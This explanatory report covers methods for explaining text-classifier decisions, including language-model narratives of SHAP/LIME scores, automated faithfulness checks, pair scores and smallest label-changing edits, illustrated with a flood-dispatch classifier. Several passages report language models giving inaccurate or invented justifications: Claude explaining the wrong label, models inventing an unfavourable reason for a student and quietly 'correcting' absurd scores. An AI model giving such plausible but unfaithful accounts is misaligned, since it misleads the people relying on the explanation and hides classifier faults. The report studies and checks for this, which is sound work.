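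GPT-3.5 also tended to leave out high-scoring words that seemed unimportant, such as function words. This makes the explanation easier to read, but it could hide faults like the newsgroup classifier's reliance on "Posting" and "Host".

In *Explaining Explanations using Large Language Models*, Lungu and Trăușan-Matu (2025) had ChatGPT, Claude and LLaMA describe LIME and SHAP scores for film reviews. When the classifier was wrong, Claude sometimes explained the correct label instead of the predicted one. After the researchers told it the actual prediction, it changed the label but kept nearly all the same reasons. ChatGPT called a phrase with a score of −0.174 the most influential, then mentioned another with a score about twice as large. The standard prompts included an instruction to leave out the numbers, so a reader normally couldn't notice the contradiction.

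The accounts sometimes helped find faults. One test review read "Would never watch again. Absolutely terrible overall. The ending was decent." The classifier gave "decent" a higher score than all the negative phrases combined, and the language models flagged this as abnormal. The researchers based these findings on their own reading of the accounts and left a user study to future work.

Newer models are more accurate, but some still change scores that seem implausible. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) asked five models to explain unfavourable decisions, such as a refused loan, using the three largest SHAP scores. The data were tables of personal details, not texts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated the direction of a score correctly 98.6% of the time, and GPT-4o mini 71.2%. In 86% of these errors, the model gave something that had counted in the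 person's favour as a reason for the decision against them.

In some cases, all three scores counted in the person's favour, and two of the models then invented a reason. One student who had never failed a class was told that their record showed past challenges. Such errors can affect some groups more than others. In data on employees, GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important feature right for 37% of women and 70% of men, mainly because more women had a length of work experience that it consistently misdescribed.

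Word scores can create the same conditions. For "Reporting neighbour stranded upstairs", the four words accounted for less than a third of the rise in the probability of "information only", and hidden markers accounted for the rest. A language model given only the words and their scores would have to write a convincing explanation from scores that don't support one.

Language models can have a strong tendency to correct false scores when describing them. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) reversed the signs in tables of SHAP scores, so that scoring goals, for example, appeared to reduce a football team's chance of winning an award. The four language models described 15% to 31% of the features with the original, sensible sign instead of the one in the table. With unaltered tables, they got at least 96% of signs right. This is a serious drawback for text classifiers,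 because highlights are most useful when they reveal absurd words, and a language model may make those words sound reasonable.

### Checking a sentence against its scores

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues also developed an automatic check. A second language model, which doesn't see the scores, extracts each feature's rank, sign and any stated value from the account, and ordinary code compares these with the original table. In a trial, the check caught all 60 accounts written from scrambled tables and wrongly flagged one of 53 correct ones. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) adds a step that sends the errors back with the correct information so that the account can be rewritten.

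For the sentence about "not good", the check would confirm the rank and sign of "not" but label "'not' reverses 'good'" an assumption, because nothing in the table corresponds to it. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried testing assumptions by their perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a piece of text is according to a language model. This can catch a strange reason, but the reversal of "good" by "not" is ordinary English and would pass whether or not the classifier had learned it.

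*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) uses a second component to grade written explanations for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. Developers should keep the accuracy grade separate, because good writing doesn't make up for getting the sign of a word's contribution wrong.

If a language model described three scores for each of 2,000 messages sent during a flood and got 98.6% of the directions right, it would still get about 84 wrong. For a dispatcher, a template with the scores next to it is probably better, although it reads less well.

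### Whether people understand sentences better

People seem to prefer sentences. In a pilot study in *LLMs for XAI* (2024), 12 of 20 participants preferred written explanations of predictions, 4 preferred bar charts and 4 had no preference. But Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that existing surveys had measured which explanations people liked, not whether the explanations were faithful.

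Feldhus and colleagues tested understanding by showing ten people a text with one kind of explanation. The participants guessed the classifier's label and rated how easy the explanation was to understand on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Coloured words | Template | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, labels guessed | 90.8% | 87.5% | 94.1% |
| Film reviews, when the classifier was wrong | 74.5% | 63.9% | 84.7% |
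| Film reviews, ease of understanding | 4.35 | 4.67 | 5.88 |
| News, labels guessed | 79.8% | 79.5% | 77.6% |
| News, when the classifier was wrong | 70.2% | 69.4% | 64.5% |
| News, ease of understanding | 5.02 | 4.90 | 5.77 |

People found GPT-3.5's accounts easiest to understand in both tasks, but predicted the classifier's output better with them only for film reviews. Part of that advantage may come from hints in the text, since the accounts included doubts about the prediction for 55% of the film reviews that the classifier got wrong. With only two classes, a reader told that the prediction looks odd can work out which class it was. Such a hint would be less useful in the news task, which had four classes.

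All the participants had a background in computational linguistics, so the results may not apply to dispatchers. Everyone saw some kind of explanation, so the study didn't test how well they would have guessed from the text alone.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes a study in which people used evidence and written explanations to check an AI system's fact-checking verdicts. They generally considered the evidence the most reliable source. For a dispatcher, the evidence is the message itself, so it should stay on the screen beside any written explanation.

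### Scoring a phrase as a unit

Software can remove "not" and "good" together instead of scoring them separately. The phrase then gets 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, which correctly measures its contribution relative to the empty text. In a longer text, a person or a program has to decide which words belong together.

*Trusting deep learning natural-language models via local and global explanations* (Ventura, Greco and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that groups words whose vectors inside the classifier are similar, removes one group at a time and reports the label before and after. For an article about the Russian oil company Yukos, removing the highlighted words changed the label from "business" to "world". The explanation showed that the classifier had learned to associate "Reuters", the name of a news agency, with business. A reader could recognise that fault without understanding word scores.

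A group can be so large that highlighting it does little to narrow down which words mattered. About a quarter of the most influential groups contained at least 35% of the tokens in a film review, or at least half of those in a news article.

In a survey, 108 people judged how relevant such groups were to the predicted label, and their ratings closely followed the tool's scores. However, 76% described themselves as experts in machine learning, and the survey included only correct predictions. It shows that people find influential phrases relevant when the classifier is right, but it did not test whether phrases help them notice errors.

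*CafGa* (2025) leaves the grouping to the user. A dispatcher could join "trapped in the attic" into one unit, and the software would score that unit and graph how the prediction changes as units are removed or added. In the user study, people with machine-learning expertise generally found the tool easy to use. Non-experts might find it harder to choose good groups. Grouping also makes it easy to miss an absurd word inside a sensible phrase.

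### Scoring a pair of words

The phrase score of −0.3 is the same for both toy classifiers, so it doesn't show whether "not" reversed "good". A pair score does:

pair score = f(not good) − f(good) − f(not) + f(empty text)

where f is the probability of "positive". For the first classifier this gives

0.2 − 0.9 − 0.3 + 0.5 = −0.5.

The score measures how far the combined effect of the two words differs from the sum of their separate effects. The empty text has a probability of 0.5. On its own, "not" lowers it by 0.2 and "good" raises it by 0.4, so "not good" would get 0.7 if the effects added up. It gets 0.2, and the difference of 0.5 is the effect of the negation.

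The second classifier treats the words independently, so its pair score is 0.2 − 0.65 − 0.05 + 0.5 = 0. The pair score separates two classifiers that looked identical with LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients. It also provides the missing check on the sentence saying that "not" reverses "good", supporting it for the first classifier and contradicting it for the second.

But pair scores are easy to misread. Suppose the flood classifier gives "rescue" a probability of 1 if a message contains "trapped" or "attic", and 0 otherwise. For a message with both words, the pair score is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Each word supports "rescue", but the score is negative because the second word adds nothing once the first is there. A dispatcher who saw a red line joining the two words would probably conclude that they counted against "rescue".

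Whether two words interact can depend on the output being explained. If we use raw scores instead of probabilities, the second toy classifier's pair score changes from 0 to +0.94. A screen can show only a few pair scores, because a text with 12 words has 66 pairs and one with 30 has 435. Pair scores also miss effects that depend on three words together.

*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compares scores for single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of phrases. The tasks involve two texts, such as a claim and the evidence for it, and each pair combines a token or phrase from one text with one from the other. In an example from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the reader has to guess how single tokens such as "California" and "USA" are connected. A phrase pair can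 link "the most populous county in the USA" with "Los Angeles County".

To find phrase pairs, the software scores token pairs, then groups strongly connected tokens into phrases and averages their scores. Sun and colleagues tested the results in 12 combinations of classifier, dataset and scoring method. Phrase pairs were the most helpful format for predicting the classifier's answers in 9 of the 12. When the test was whether removing the chosen words changed the prediction, single tokens did best in 7 of the 12, probably because phrases include words that don't matter.

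However, the "reader" that predicted the answers was another trained model. Sun and colleagues argue that such tests correlate with human results, but they did not show the pairs to people, and they left tasks with a single text to future work. We therefore can't tell from their results whether a dispatcher would understand lines drawn between words in a message.

### The smallest edit that changes the label

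A counterfactual explanation, as Zia and Malik define it, shows the smallest change to the input that would have produced a different outcome. For a short text, software can find one by deleting each word in turn and rerunning the classifier, then doing the same with each pair of words, and so on until the label changes.

| Edit to "not good" | Probability of "positive" | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | negative |
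| Delete "good" | 0.3 | negative |
| Delete "not" | 0.9 | positive |

The screen could then show "Without 'not', the answer would be 'positive'." Anyone with access to the classifier can verify this by running it once. Testing every one-word deletion in a 12-word message takes 12 runs, and testing every pair takes 66 more, far fewer than LIME's 5,000. Replacing words takes longer. With ten possible replacements for each word, there are 120 ways to replace one word and 6,600 ways to replace two.

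A highlight shows roughly how much a word counted, but not whether the label depended on it. The smallest edit that changes the label shows which words it depended on, but not how much each one counted. It also handles redundant words better. If "trapped" and "attic" are each enough for "rescue", leave-one-out gives both a score of zero, but a search for the smallest edit would continue until it had deleted both.

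An edit shows only the words that had to change. For "not good", deleting "not" changes the label for both toy classifiers, so the edit leaves out "good" and can't show which classifier handles negation. Several edits may also be equally small, and a reader who sees only one could easily think the words it changed were the only ones that mattered.

The main advantage for non-experts is that they can judge an edit using what they know about the subject. Suppose the classifier labels the message "my neighbour is trapped in the attic and the water is rising" as "information only", and the smallest edit that changes the label to "rescue" is replacing "my neighbour is" with "I am". The dispatcher would see that the classifier treats reports about other people as less urgent. Colouring the word "neighbour" would only suggest this. But if changing "trapped" to "resting" moved a message out of "rescue",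 the dispatcher would have no reason for concern, because the correct label would have changed too.

Ventura and colleagues give a real example of two texts that should have had the same label. A toxic-comment classifier gave "Politician-1 is an awesome man" a 0.17 probability of being toxic and "Politician-1 is an intellectual" 0.89. The two sentences differ by more than the smallest possible edit, but readers can see that something is wrong without understanding machine learning.

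As with deletion tests, the label may change only because the edit left a broken sentence. A language model can write fluent replacements, which Mihaila and colleagues use to compute word scores. But if a replacement changes several things at once, readers can't tell which change mattered.

User tests of this kind of explanation have been less encouraging than the idea suggests. Alongside LIME, Hase and Bansal tested a method that showed students a review changing step by step until the classifier's answer changed. This method did not clearly help the students predict the classifier's answers for other film reviews. In the study by Arora and colleagues, people who edited hotel reviews without any highlights were also poor at guessing the classifier's answers.

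Both experiments tested whether people could learn how a classifier behaves in general. A dispatcher wants to know about only one message, and a single edit may be more useful for that. The town could test this by adding a third group to its test with old messages and showing that group the label, the classifier's confidence and the smallest edit that changes the label.
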